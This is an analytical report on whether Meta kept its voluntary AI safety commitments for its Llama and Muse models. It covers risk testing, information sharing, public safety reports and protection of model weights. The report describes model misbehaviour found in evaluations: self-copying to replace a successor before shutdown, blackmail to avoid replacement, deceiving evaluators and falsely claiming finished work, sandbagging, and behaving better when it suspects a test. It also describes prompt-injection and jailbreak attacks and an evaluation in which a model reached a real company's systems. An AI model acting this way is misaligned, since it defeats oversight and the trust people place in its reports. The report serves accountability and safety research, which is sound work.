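Outside testers from HandshakeAI also spent about 149 hours attacking the assistant, and nine of their 58 jailbreak attempts worked. After Meta made changes, they retried 34 lines of attack that had succeeded against earlier versions, and two worked. But the testers prioritized sexual, violent and non-violent crimes, and self-harm, so their work adds little evidence on the dangers in the pledge. Scale AI also ran a private benchmark of severely harmful requests, on which a lower score is safer. Muse Spark scored 20.3 and the assistant 24.0, better than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 29.8 but worse than Claude Opus 4.6's 13.0.

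None of the published weapons tests cover radiological or nuclear material. Llama 2 is the only release discussed here with a published finding on nuclear weapons, which consists of one word, "marginal".

### Muse Spark and hacking

The best outside evidence on any of the five areas comes from Irregular, a security company that tests AI models on realistic hacking tasks. Irregular ran Muse Spark with its own software on its own private challenges, so Meta could not have trained the model on the answers.

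Irregular first gave Muse Spark 27 tasks that each tested a single skill, with 20 attempts at each. According to Meta's summary, the model solved 19 of them at least once. Irregular then set ten longer scenarios in which an attacker has to break into one machine and move through a network to a final target. Muse Spark completed none. It could usually explore the network and sometimes got into the first machine, but it never moved on to others.

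Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the same pattern. Irregular judged that the model could help a skilled operator with narrow tasks but "does not materially alter the cyber threat landscape in its current form". The article also announced that Irregular had started working with Meta, so it was not a disinterested critic. Still, Meta's own tests are consistent with that judgment. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of a public set of hacking puzzles on the first try, compared with 93% for Claude Opus 4.6.

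### Muse Spark, tools and society

Meta tested Muse Spark's tool use before offering the model in products that gave it extensive use of tools. On AgentHarm, a public benchmark of multi-step malicious tasks, Muse Spark scored 26%, compared with 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 (lower is safer). Meta also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. On one benchmark, 11.7% of these attacks succeeded against Muse Spark on the first try, compared with 0.2% against Claude.

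Control of physical systems came up only as part of other tests. One biology task was to write a script for a liquid-handling laboratory robot, and Irregular's scenarios included attacks on industrial control equipment. Neither is a dedicated test of whether the model could safely operate machinery.

Meta's coverage of societal risks is uneven. In a privacy test with invented user profiles, Muse Spark revealed 78.3% of users' personal details in at least one setting where they did not belong. Meta also measured how well the model predicted the preferences of people in five countries. It gave no figures for its broader checks on harmful content, and said only that the assistant met internal standards.

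### What Apollo Research found

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people in charge of them, ran another set of outside tests, including the closest thing in Meta's published work to a test of self-replication.

In this test, Muse Spark was told to achieve a goal at almost any cost. It then found company messages showing that the goal conflicted with the company's priorities, that it would soon be shut down, and that its replacement was already on a server it could reach. Meta reports that the model "often copied itself to the new server and replaced the successor model", but does not say how often.

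The result shows that Muse Spark will sometimes copy itself when a scenario pushes it hard to do so, but not that it could escape from Meta's real servers or keep itself running afterwards. As Meta points out, the scenario was simple and artificial, with no realistic monitoring. But Meta had not tested for this behavior in 2024, and the result suggests that it was worth testing for.

Apollo also tested Muse Spark without such strong pressure, and the model misled people or hid information in 8% of cases on average. The rate reached 30% on impossible coding tasks, where the model falsely claimed to have finished.

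These figures may be too low. Apollo found that, of all the models it had examined, Muse Spark most often recognised that it was being tested. In its written reasoning, the model called scenarios "alignment tests", mentioned Apollo by name, and gave the test as its reason for behaving well. Apollo warned that this made it difficult to tell genuine good behaviour from behaviour meant for the examiners.

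Meta followed this up on its own tests of the model's behaviour. Muse Spark voiced suspicion that it was being tested in just under a fifth of cases on public benchmarks, but in only 1% to 2% on Meta's unpublished ones. Its training data may have included material about the public tests, or the unpublished ones may have been more realistic.

Meta then compared the model's behaviour when it said it suspected a test with its behaviour when it did not. It found a significant difference in three of 20 evaluations and described this as limited evidence of an effect. That reading is favourable to Meta. The report gives detailed comparisons for only nine tests, and in some of those the model voiced suspicion just three times, far too few to reveal a difference. In all three tests with a significant difference, Muse Spark did better when it suspected a test. For example, when asked about images that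 were missing, it made up an answer 14% of the time when suspicious and 32% otherwise. This pattern is what one would expect if suspicion caused the improvement, but it does not prove that, because the suspicious cases may have differed in other ways.

This matters most for tests of how a model tends to behave. Tests of what it can do are more reliable, because a model cannot fake the ability to solve a problem. But it can do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Meta looked for sandbagging in chemistry and biology tests and found that Muse Spark hardly ever mentioned being tested. When Meta told the model that a high score would lead to its shutdown, its average score fell by about 4 percentage points. Apollo found a 32% rate of underperformance in tests that stated how the results would affect the model's release.

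Sandbagging could not overturn Meta's conclusion on chemical and biological weapons, because Meta already considered the model dangerous without safeguards. It would matter more for hacking, where Meta relied on low scores to conclude that the risk was limited, but Meta concentrated its sandbagging tests on chemistry and biology. Irregular's results are somewhat reassuring, because the model did well at the earlier stages of each attack before failing at a specific one. Deliberate failure could produce the same pattern, but a lack of skill is the simpler explanation.

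### Muse Spark 1.1: better at hacking, harder to misuse

Three months later, Muse Spark 1.1 was much better at hacking. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives these results for single attempts:

| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Public hacking puzzles (Cybench) | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| Reproducing flaws in real software (CyberGym) | 43.5% | 59.0% |
| Irregular's full attack scenarios | 0% | 0.5% |

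The last figure is one success in 200 attempts, but it understates the change. The new model gained a foothold in six of the ten scenarios, up from three, and got further into the network in four, up from none. It was still weak at turning known flaws into working attacks, solving only 5 of 869 such tasks in two hours. Meta concluded that it could no longer rule out a high cyber risk without safeguards. The report does not say whether Irregular ran its challenges itself this time.

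Testing a more capable model also carries risks. During a 2026 cybersecurity test by outside testers, Muse Spark 1.1 reached a real company's systems. Such tests are supposed to stay within systems set aside for them, so their safety depends on the testers' precautions as well as on the model.

Muse Spark 1.1 did slightly better than its predecessor on most chemistry and biology tests. Meta gives no new scores for the 44 bottleneck tasks and refers readers to the April report.

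Both Meta and outside testers found that the safeguards had improved. On Meta's general test of harmful requests, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time, down from 25.2% for the first Muse Spark. (That older model had scored 44.6% in April, before Meta revised its grading.) On Scale AI's benchmark, where lower is better, the score fell from 20.2 to 12.3, the best of the five models compared. Gray Swan, a security company, tried prompt injection and succeeded on the first attempt 0.3% of the time, down from 6.1%. When it tried 100 different attacks on each target, however, it succeeded against 23.8% of the targets.

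This time the results on tool use applied directly to the product, because Meta was also selling access to outside developers, who could connect the model to their own tools. In one of Meta's tests, an attacker tried to steal a password-like key by hiding instructions in the documentation that a coding assistant reads. The attack worked 24.2% of the time on the first try and 68.2% of the time within five tries. Meta advised developers to add their own protections.

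The most striking change was in a test where the model manages a company's email and can avoid being replaced, or protect its goal, only by doing something harmful such as blackmail. The first Muse Spark took the harmful action in 47.7% of cases and Muse Spark 1.1 in 1.1%. But the new model also voiced suspicion of a test in about 79% of cases, and Meta found that suspicion was associated with a significant difference in behaviour. Meta adds that the model acted harmfully only about 4% of the time even when it was suspicious. If these figures come from the same set of runs, they cannot all be right, because 4% of 79% is about 3%, which is more than the overall 1.1%. They would fit if the 4% referred to runs *without* suspicion. In that case, the model behaved worse when it did not suspect a test, and the low overall rate would partly reflect how easily it recognised the test.

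Meta's loss-of-control tests for Muse Spark 1.1 include one of whether the model can complete a hidden task while another AI monitors it. The model completed both the hidden task and its official one in 6.8% of attempts. The tests do not include a repeat of Apollo's self-copying test.

### Verdicts

The table shows what Meta published in each area. "None" means no published test, and Meta may have done more in private.

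| Model | Biological, chemical, radiological | Hacking | Tools and physical systems | Self-copying | Societal risks | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | "Marginal", no scores | "Marginal", no scores | None | None | Toxicity and bias scores | Vendors; DEF CON after release |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No significant uplift; radiological not covered | No significant uplift | Tool misuse only | None | Rule-breaking rates, including hate speech | None named |
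| Llama 4 | Tests described, no results | Conclusion, no scores | None | None | Some figures on political bias | None named |
| Muse Spark | Detailed scores; radiological not covered | Detailed scores | Tool misuse; physical systems only in passing | Often copied itself under pressure | Privacy scores; no figures for harmful content | Irregular, Apollo, Scale AI, HandshakeAI |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Detailed scores; radiological not covered | Detailed scores | Tool misuse; physical systems only in passing | No repeat of Apollo's test | Mainly harmful-content tests | Scale AI, Gray Swan |

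Meta missed this commitment in both 2023 and 2024 because it did not test specifically for self-replication. This was also part of the reason it lost a point for red-teaming in the study by Wang and colleagues. Meta has a good excuse for Llama 2, which came out before it signed the pledge. Its excuse for Llama 3.1, the pledge's limited scope, is weaker.

**Meta's 2025 testing can't be verified.** Meta said it tested Llama 4 for chemical, biological and cyber risks, but published almost nothing about the results or the testers. No public evidence shows whether it had started testing for self-replication by then.

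**Meta met this commitment in 2026, except on radiological risks, where its compliance can't be verified.** For Muse Spark, Meta brought in several outside testers and published the results, including some unflattering ones. It covered the other four areas at least in part, though it did little on physical systems. The pledge calls for "significant attention" to each danger but sets no minimum, so this coverage is probably enough.

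## What did Meta tell governments, other companies and the public about its models' risks?

In the second White House pledge, Meta committed to sharing information on risks with other companies and governments, and in the sixth, to reporting to the public. Meta joined the kind of bodies the second pledge calls for, but there is little evidence of what it told them. Its public reports were substantial for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, thin for Llama 4 and far more detailed for the first Muse models.

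### Joining a forum

In the headline of the second pledge, companies promise to "work toward" sharing information about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The paragraph beneath it is easier to check, because it requires each company to set up or join a forum that develops shared safety standards. The forum "can" help its members share information on new capabilities and threats, but it doesn't have to. Companies also promise to "engage closely with governments", as appropriate, and none of these promises has a deadline.

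Meta joined two such bodies, the US AI Safety Institute Consortium and the Frontier Model Forum. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, launched the consortium in February 2024 to get help from companies, universities and other groups in writing AI safety guidelines. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in July 2023, the same month they and Meta signed the White House commitments. Meta and Amazon joined the forum in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit.

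For ten months, Meta did not belong to the main association in which its closest rivals discussed safety. This did not break the pledge, because the pledge had no deadline and the Consortium would have counted as a forum.

The Forum's work fits the pledge well. According to Wang and colleagues, it consults its members and publishes technical reports, partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments. Several are about putting safety frameworks into practice. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. Meta was a member by then, so the agreement covers it.

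### What membership proves

Membership of the Consortium proves very little, since all 16 companies in the White House study belonged to it. Wang and colleagues gave every company a point for belonging to a forum, but did not automatically give a second for sharing information on risks, because it was unclear whether companies shared any in the Consortium.

Meta's membership of the Frontier Model Forum is better evidence, and the 2025 agreement is better still. A new way to jailbreak one company's model may also work on its rivals' models, so the company needs a channel for warning them privately. Meta has had such a channel since 2025 at the latest.

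Neither the membership nor the agreement shows that Meta ever warned another company about a specific danger or acted on a warning it received. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. But the Forum could publish how many warnings its members exchange each year without describing them.

Meta met the part of the pledge about joining a forum. Whether it has shared anything important with other companies is unverifiable.

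### Access for governments

The most useful thing a developer can give a government is access to a model before release. Officials can then run their own tests, including ones that draw on classified knowledge of weapons, while the developer can still fix problems or cancel the release. Testing an open model can prevent harm from it only before release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

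Neither set of commitments explicitly requires early access. However, under paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments, companies that withhold details from the public should still share them with "trusted actors", including their home governments, as appropriate. The White House text has no such provision.

In April 2024 Politico reported that Meta had not let the UK's AI Safety Institute test its next model before release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every country and that Meta's main relationship was with the US AI Safety Institute.

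That relationship did not lead to an agreement between Meta and the US institute like the memoranda OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, which gave the institute direct access to their models for risk assessments. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only two of the 16 companies to get the study's point for sharing information with the government. Wang and colleagues did not count sales to agencies, executives' testimony to Congress or answers to investigators, because a company can do all of these without volunteering anything about a model's dangers.

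The evidence from 2026 is harder to interpret. The outside testers that Meta credited for Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1, such as Irregular and Apollo Research, are private organisations. Meta also reports that it gave "a small set of external users" access to Muse Spark 1.1 before launch, without naming them. At least one person outside Meta with early access, the software developer Simon Willison, had no connection to government. He writes in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (Willison, 2026) that he used a few days of preview access to write a plug-in. Such a preview helps a company find bugs and get publicity, but it does not replace a government safety test.

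In June 2026, a month before that launch, an executive order set up a voluntary federal review of AI models. Taking part would be an obvious way for Meta to show that it engages closely with the US government. The governance section of Meta's report on Muse Spark 1.1 does not mention the review, though Meta may have taken part without announcing it. The section says that Meta followed its own framework, assessed the model before and after adding safeguards, and released it first to the small group.

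Meta does not describe its full set of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse because, it says, disclosure would weaken them. That is a good reason to withhold the details from the public but not from the US government, and paragraph VII was written for cases like this. Whether Meta shared the details with the government cannot be verified, nor can its participation in the federal review.

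### What a public report must contain

The sixth pledge is easier to judge because it is a promise to publish. It calls for a report on every new significant release within scope. Each report should include four things:

- the safety evaluations the company ran;
- important limitations that affect what the model is suitable for;
- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
- the results of the adversarial tests used to decide whether it was fit for release.

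Companies may leave out evaluations of dangerous capabilities where publishing them would be irresponsible. The text sets no deadline for reports, but a report is much more useful on the day a model is released, when people are deciding whether to use the model and how much to trust it.

| Model | Release | Main report | Date of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | Research paper with a model card | Same day |
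| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | Research paper and model card | Same day |
| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | Model card and launch article | Same day |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Safety & Preparedness Report | 28 April 2026 |
| Muse Spark, Contemplating mode | Announced 8 April 2026 | Shorter Safety & Preparedness Report | 3 June 2026 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | Evaluation Report | Same day |
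| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | Model card | Linked from the launch article |

### From Llama 2 to Llama 4

Meta's Llama 2 paper set a good standard, even though it predates the pledge. In it, Meta reported results for toxicity and bias, described its red-teaming, and warned that testing had been in English and could not cover every situation. Meta listed forbidden uses in a separate policy. The main gap was on weapons, where Meta later gave only a one-word description, "marginal".

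The paper on the Llama 3 series was longer and better. It described the uplift studies and their conclusions but left out the underlying scores, and it gave figures for several kinds of adversarial test. In the model card, Meta listed the eight languages it supported and told developers what the model was not meant for. Coverage of fairness and bias was weaker. On the whole, Meta met the sixth pledge for Llama 3.1.

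With Llama 4, Meta stopped publishing a long research paper at launch and relied on the model card and an article. The card names the severe risks Meta tested for but gives almost no results, so it lacks the fourth item on the list and much of the first. The exception for information that would be irresponsible to publish probably doesn't cover these results, because an attacker would learn very little from a bare score, and Meta itself published some of the model's biology scores a year later.

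Meta's account of what Llama 4 could do was also misleading. The pledge's headline covers capabilities as well as risks, and Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, reports that Meta boosted some of Llama 4's published benchmark scores by using specialised versions that it did not release. The general public version performed worse, and Meta later admitted this. Inflating a model's abilities is less dangerous than hiding its risks, but people can't judge what a model is suitable for from a different model's scores.

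Meta did not keep the sixth pledge for Llama 4. It has a fairly good argument that the pledge did not cover the model, because Llama 4 was well behind the best models of its time.

The decline also shows up in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly study that scores developers on 100 questions about how they build their models, what risks the models carry and how people use them. Meta came first in 2023 with 54 points and scored 60 in 2024, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gave it 31. Part of that drop may reflect a harder test, because the researchers had changed many of the questions and the average also fell, from 58 to 40. Meta's score still fell further than the average, by 29 points compared with 18.

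The Index covers much more than the pledge does. Meta can lose points for not disclosing its training data or the computing power it used, neither of which the White House asked about. The score of 31 therefore doesn't measure how well Meta kept its pledge, though it supports the view that Meta became less open around the time of Llama 4. The score also predates the Muse models.

### Was the Muse Spark report late?

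On the day it launched Muse Spark, Meta promised to report its models' risks better. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced the Safety & Preparedness Report, a new type of document that would include risk assessments, test results, the reasons for each release decision and the limitations Meta was still working on. Meta said it would also explain where its evaluations fell short.

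It is unclear whether Meta published the Muse Spark report late. The report is dated 28 April 2026, 20 days after the model went live in the Meta AI app, which suggests that it was. But Meta's launch article on safety, dated 8 April, lists the report among the things Meta was presenting "today". The main launch article, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), also dated 8 April, says full results "are available" in the report.

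Meta may have published an earlier version of the report on 8 April and replaced it with the one dated 28 April, or it may have edited the articles once the report was ready. Web articles often keep their original date after an edit, so their current wording does not prove that the report existed at launch.

News coverage weakly supports the second explanation. Kahn covered the launch for Fortune on 8 April and described the safety findings in some detail. He attributed Apollo Research's findings to Meta's blog post and mentioned no separate report. But a journalist writing on launch day might easily leave out a 150-page document or not have time to read it.

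The report was probably late, then, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Even if it was late, Meta did not break the sixth pledge, which has no deadline. California's stricter SB 53 requires a developer to publish its report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, though this would apply to Muse Spark only if its training passed the law's computing threshold.

The delay matters mainly because neither launch article mentioned that, without safeguards, Muse Spark probably reached the "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons. Meta put that finding on the first page of the report. Meta also said that, given how it was deploying the model, Muse Spark "falls within safe margins across all frontier risk categories we measured". The two statements are consistent, because the safe-margins statement describes the model with its safeguards. But someone who read only the articles would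 not have known how much depended on those safeguards.

Meta was also more confident in the articles than in the report about loss of control, the risk that a model acts on its own in ways people cannot stop. In the articles, it wrote that its evaluations "confirm" that Muse Spark lacks the necessary autonomy. In the report, it concluded that its tests "most likely" reflect what the model can do, and acknowledged in a footnote that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the tests look credible, which behavioural tests alone can't rule out.

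Meta did report one awkward finding in the launch article itself. Apollo had found that Muse Spark often recognised when it was being tested. Kahn's coverage confirms that the finding was public on launch day.

### What the first Muse report contains

The Muse Spark report includes all four things the pledge requires. It has chapters on severe risks, resistance to attack, the model's behaviour and harmful content, and a summary that compares Muse Spark with three leading rivals, including on tests where Muse Spark came last or nearly last. Meta also published the margins of error it had left out of its account of the Llama 3 uplift studies.

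Some of the comparisons are less direct than they look, and Meta flags several of these in footnotes. For one set of 40 hacking puzzles, for example, Meta took Claude Opus 4.6's result from Anthropic's report and noted that Anthropic had used only 37 of them. Meta gave no scores for Claude on the tests of chemical and biological ability, because the model refused too many questions.

The report's discussion of societal risks covers privacy, cultural differences and harmful content, though it gives few figures for harmful content. This is enough for the sixth pledge, which requires only a "discussion" of such risks. Meta met that pledge for Muse Spark.

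### Reports on later versions

The launch article also announced Contemplating mode, in which several copies of the model work on parts of a problem in parallel. Meta published the mode's scores on two difficult benchmarks that day, including 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, and said the mode would reach users gradually. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) is dated 3 June, eight weeks after Meta published those scores. It is less clear when users first got access. The report's summary ends with the decision to release the mode, which would fit a June launch, but Meta had already written in the April article that it was "releasing" the mode.

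The Contemplating report is much shorter than the first one and covers only severe risks. Meta repeated the tests that it thought extra reasoning would affect and relied on earlier results for the rest. For instance, it assumed that Contemplating mode was no better than ordinary Muse Spark at carrying out hacking tasks, because users could reach it only through a chat window and could not connect their own tools. This shortcut was reasonable and Meta explained it openly, but it means the report contains no new information about what the mode could do with tools. Meta postponed a full assessment of one of its three categories of chemical and biological harm until a future release makes it necessary.

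Meta published mixed results for Contemplating mode. It scored higher than ordinary Muse Spark on most of the science tests, but its refusal rate on the main biosecurity benchmark fell from 98.0% to 95.4%, and its score on a test of honesty under pressure fell from 89.1 to 82.5.

Meta published its report on Muse Spark 1.1 the same day it released the model. The report carries that date, and Willison linked to it and discussed one of its odder sections that day. It is more than 110 pages long and adds a chapter on general capabilities, which the first report lacked.

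But the second report has no equivalent of the first report's chapter on harmful content, its privacy test or its section on cultural differences. It does include tests of whether people can trick the model into breaking content rules. For the wider effects that the pledge calls societal risks, readers have to go back to the April report and assume that the new version behaves in much the same way. Meta met the pledge on safety tests, limitations and adversarial results, but only weakly on societal risks.

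The two reports are also harder to compare because some scores for the original Muse Spark changed between them. In April, Meta reported that the model averaged 46.2 on a group of tests of biological design software. In July, Meta reported 39.2 for the same model and 55.2 for Muse Spark 1.1. The new version improved by 16 points against the July baseline but only 9 against the April one. Changes to the tasks or the grading could explain the original model's lower score in July.

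Meta then released updates faster, reaching version 1.3 by September. The pledge doesn't specify whether a small update counts as a "significant" release that needs its own report. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) shows that the company made the existing reasoning modes available on 2 September but held back a new, more powerful one until it had finished additional safety testing. By contrast, Meta had announced Contemplating mode eight weeks before the date on the safety report.

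Meta published a report for Muse Wonder, its most capable model, and so met that part of the pledge. The launch article has a section on safety and links to the report for details of the evaluations. Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*, covered the launch the next day. The link's address labels the report a model card, which can be anything from a page of notes to a full safety assessment. The link alone doesn't show whether the card contains all four required items, so judging its completeness would require evidence from the card itself.

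### The other three pledges

Meta also promised to help people identify AI-made content, to prioritise research on societal risks and to work on society's greatest challenges. The first promise is specific enough to check, and Meta kept it, on the evidence up to the end of 2024. Wang and colleagues gave it the full score for marking images and sound and for working on industry standards. The other two are too vague to test. The seventh pledge, on societal risks, commits companies "generally" to goals such as advancing privacy and protecting children, but doesn't specify how much is enough or whether harmful conduct elsewhere in the business counts against them. The eighth, on society's challenges, covers support for AI education and for research on problems like climate change and cancer, so one partnership and one free course could satisfy most of it. Meta earned three of four points for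 the seventh and two of three for the eighth. Those scores show only that it did some relevant work.

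## Did Meta protect the weights it had not released?

Public evidence does not show whether Meta kept its third White House pledge, to protect unreleased model weights. Meta has described its security only in general terms. One of its models probably leaked after the company signed the pledge, but only a day before Meta released it to the public.

### What the pledge requires

The headline commits companies to "invest in" safeguards against hackers and insiders. The paragraph beneath it in the White House text sets three requirements:

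- Only people whose jobs require it may have access to the weights.
- The company must run a "robust" programme for detecting insider threats, in line with how it protects its most valuable trade secrets.
- Staff must store and work with the weights in a secure environment, to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release".

Under these requirements, a company that guards its trade secrets badly could guard its weights just as badly and still comply. A leak would not automatically break the pledge either, because a secure environment only has to reduce the risk of one.

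This pledge matters even for a developer that plans to give the weights away, because a leak removes its option to cancel the release. In its 2025 framework, for example, Meta said it would not release a model it rated as high risk. Withholding the model would achieve little if copies were already circulating.

A leaked copy might also be an early version, from before the company finished its safety tests or taught the model to refuse dangerous requests. Some models may never be released. Meta announced Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, without a release date, and has kept the Muse models on its own servers.

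A thief might also take a version made only for testing. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes one such version, a copy of Muse Spark without alignment training that already lacks most of the model's refusals.

### The leak before the pledge

Meta lost control of one model before it signed. On 24 February 2023 it offered LLaMA, the first model in the series, to researchers, government agencies and non-governmental organisations that applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that the model leaked on the message board 4chan a week later. Users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models, and Meta sent takedown requests. Simon Willison, the developer who later previewed Muse Spark 1.1, got the 13-billion-parameter version running on a laptop.

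This leak came more than four months before Meta signed the White House pledge in July 2023, so it can't count against that pledge. Meta had also chosen to share those weights with outsiders, so the leak is weak evidence about security inside the company. But it showed Meta, before the signing, that a developer cannot get leaked weights back.

### Did Llama 3.1 405B leak?

The second case is less certain. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. That day, GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reported that the model had "allegedly" leaked the day before through a Hugging Face repository, apparently by accident. It also reported that 4chan users were offering the model as a download of almost 820 gigabytes. VentureBeat's coverage of the release mentioned "an alleged leak yesterday" without giving details. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B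 Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM* also described a leak on 4chan, but said the repository was on GitHub and had since disappeared.

None of these three sources is strong, and all of them may have relied on the same online posts. Some of the excitement was also about leaked benchmark scores (Dataconomy, 2024), which people can share without having the model.

The size of the download is better evidence. Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes, so 405 billion weights take up about 810 gigabytes, close to the reported size. Meta does not appear to have confirmed or denied the leak. The weights probably did leak, most likely through a repository that was open to the public too early, but it is unclear whether the repository belonged to Meta.

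Other companies may well have had copies of the weights before release. VentureBeat lists Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Dell, Databricks and Groq among those offering the model at launch, and they presumably needed the weights beforehand to set up their services. An open release therefore increases the number of people who need access in the last days before publication.

If the leak happened, unreleased weights got out without Meta's approval, which the secure environment should make less likely. Meta could still argue that the model fell just outside the pledge's scope.

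The leak probably did almost no harm. Meta had already decided to release the model and published its safety findings the next day, so the leak gave users access only about a day early. One mistake doesn't prove that Meta's security was inadequate overall. The leak still counts modestly against Meta, mainly because Meta could not undo the same mistake with a model it had decided to withhold.

DailyAI's *Meta releases Llama 3.1 models, sticks with open strategy* (2024) quotes an open letter from the day of the release, in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that stealing models is "relatively easy" and that most technology companies are far from preventing it. He was defending open release, arguing that keeping models closed gains little if foreign governments can steal them anyway. He may not have had Meta in mind, but the argument was awkward coming from a company that had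 promised a year earlier to prevent such theft.

### From a restated pledge to two frameworks

Meta described its weight security in October 2023, in its statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit. It said that it trained and tested models in physically secured computing environments, with insider-threat programmes that matched the level of risk. But on the pledge itself, it mostly repeated the White House wording in the future tense, saying it "will limit access" and "will have in place" a programme to detect insider threats. It applied these promises only to frontier systems "as defined in the White House Commitments", a definition that on the strictest reading excludes every model Meta has released.

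The statement helps explain why Wang and colleagues later gave Meta a zero on this pledge. The score was slightly harsh on insider threats, since Meta described its general programmes in the present tense. But it did not say that they covered the weights of its most advanced models.

Meta's safety frameworks, which base the required security on how dangerous a model is, became more specific over time. The table compares the February 2025 version with the April 2026 version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

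| Risk threshold | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Access for "a small number of experts"; protection against hacking and theft as far as "technically feasible and commercially practicable" | "Heightened access controls", overseen by named senior officials; protection against tampering and theft, with the same limit on feasibility and cost |
| High | Access for "a core research team"; protection against hacking and theft | "Heightened access controls"; protection against tampering and theft |
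| Moderate (2026: moderate or lower) | Measures "will depend on the release strategy" | Measures "will depend on the deployment strategy" |

The wording for moderate models doesn't specify a minimum level of protection. That makes sense after an open release, when the weights are already public, but it is less helpful before one.

The phrase "commercially practicable" is harder to defend. "Technically feasible" already allows for the fact that no company can promise perfect security against a determined government. Adding "commercially practicable" lets Meta use weaker protection to save money, and only for critical models, whose theft would do the most damage. Neither version has this exception for high-risk models.

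The 2026 version is weaker on access. In 2025 Meta said roughly who could work with a dangerous model, and an auditor could have compared a list of names with that limit. The 2026 version requires "heightened" controls, but Meta doesn't specify what they add to the ordinary ones. In the framework's change log, Meta mentions that each threshold triggers suitable security processes, but not that it dropped the limits on who gets access.

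Meta probably had a practical reason for the change. In 2025 it planned to keep high-risk models unreleased, so a core research team was enough. In 2026 it began to allow deploying such models once safeguards had reduced the risk, and running a product on this scale takes many engineers. The new version is dated 7 April 2026, the day before Meta launched Muse Spark, which it rated as probably high risk without safeguards. It would have been very hard for Meta to launch Muse Spark under the old access limit.

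In other respects the 2026 version is stronger. It covers tampering as well as theft, since someone who can alter weights could change how a model behaves without anyone noticing. Meta also says that it maintains "a baseline of controls" for frontier models it releases under the framework, though it does not list those controls.

In the new framework, Meta also lists, among the dangers that need more research, a model that exploits a security flaw to copy its own weights elsewhere, perhaps during testing. In Apollo Research's artificial test, Muse Spark often copied itself to another server. Real test environments can also fail. During a 2026 cybersecurity test, a Meta model reached another company's systems. A spokesperson quoted by Willison (2026) blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had given the model internet access. Nothing in that account suggests that the model's weights leaked.

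### What the Muse reports disclose

In the 2026 framework, Meta promised that its preparedness reports would include an overview of how it protects weights from external and internal threats. The Muse Spark report has a short section on this, in which Meta describes five practices:

- It keeps a central inventory of its weights and where they are, and looks for copies that nobody has registered.
- It gives each saved version of a model a sensitivity score, and higher scores bring stricter controls.
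- It limits who can read or change the weights.
- It monitors continuously for unauthorised access, tampering and theft, and investigates incidents.
- It studies likely attackers and uses what it learns to improve its defences.

These are sensible measures. Searching for unregistered copies, for instance, might catch a stray repository like the one in the 2024 reports. Meta would probably now earn the study's point for describing security measures specific to weights. The list roughly matches the pledge, although Meta does not say that access depends on a person's job or mention a programme for insider threats.

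But nobody outside Meta can check any of it. Meta does not say how many people have access to the unreleased weights, which kinds of attackers it expects to stop, or whether any outsider has tested its defences.

The report also leaves out whether Meta followed its own rules for a high-risk model. Under the framework, a model's risk rating before safeguards determines which security measures Meta must have in place before deployment. Muse Spark's rating should therefore have required the heightened access controls. Meta may well have introduced them, but the report's security section does not mention them or give the model's sensitivity score.

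For Muse Spark 1.1, Meta wrote two sentences on weight security, saying that the same practices continued. By then, Meta could no longer rule out a high risk from hacking as well as from chemical and biological weapons, and readers cannot tell whether it added any protection in response.

The gap matters because Meta's case for releasing the Muse models depends on keeping the weights secret. When Meta tested Muse Spark, it did not consider attackers who retrain the model to remove its safeguards, because it assumed users had no access to the weights. That assumption is reasonable for people who use the model through an app. But someone who stole the weights could retrain the model and would also escape the filters and monitoring on Meta's servers, so Meta's conclusion that the remaining risk was moderate or lower would no longer hold.

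The risk of weight theft affects how Meta rates a model. For chemical and biological risks, Meta partly defines a critical model as one that could meaningfully contribute to an attack before full deployment, including after someone steals its weights. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would substantially contribute to an attack if deployed without safeguards, and a stolen copy would be at least as dangerous. On a literal reading, Muse Spark is rated high rather than critical partly because Meta trusts its own security. The public evidence for that trust is the list of five practices.

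### How much should Meta reveal?

Meta has good reason to keep some details secret, because full disclosure could make the weights less safe. A thief would benefit from knowing where copies of the weights are, which tools monitor them and what sets off an alarm.

That argument doesn't justify withholding everything. Disclosing that an auditor has inspected a server doesn't help anyone break into it. The White House study found that other developers had revealed more. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that it limits how quickly data can leave the systems that hold its weights. A thief would therefore need longer to copy the weights and would be easier to catch, and a thief who knew about the limit would still have to get around it.

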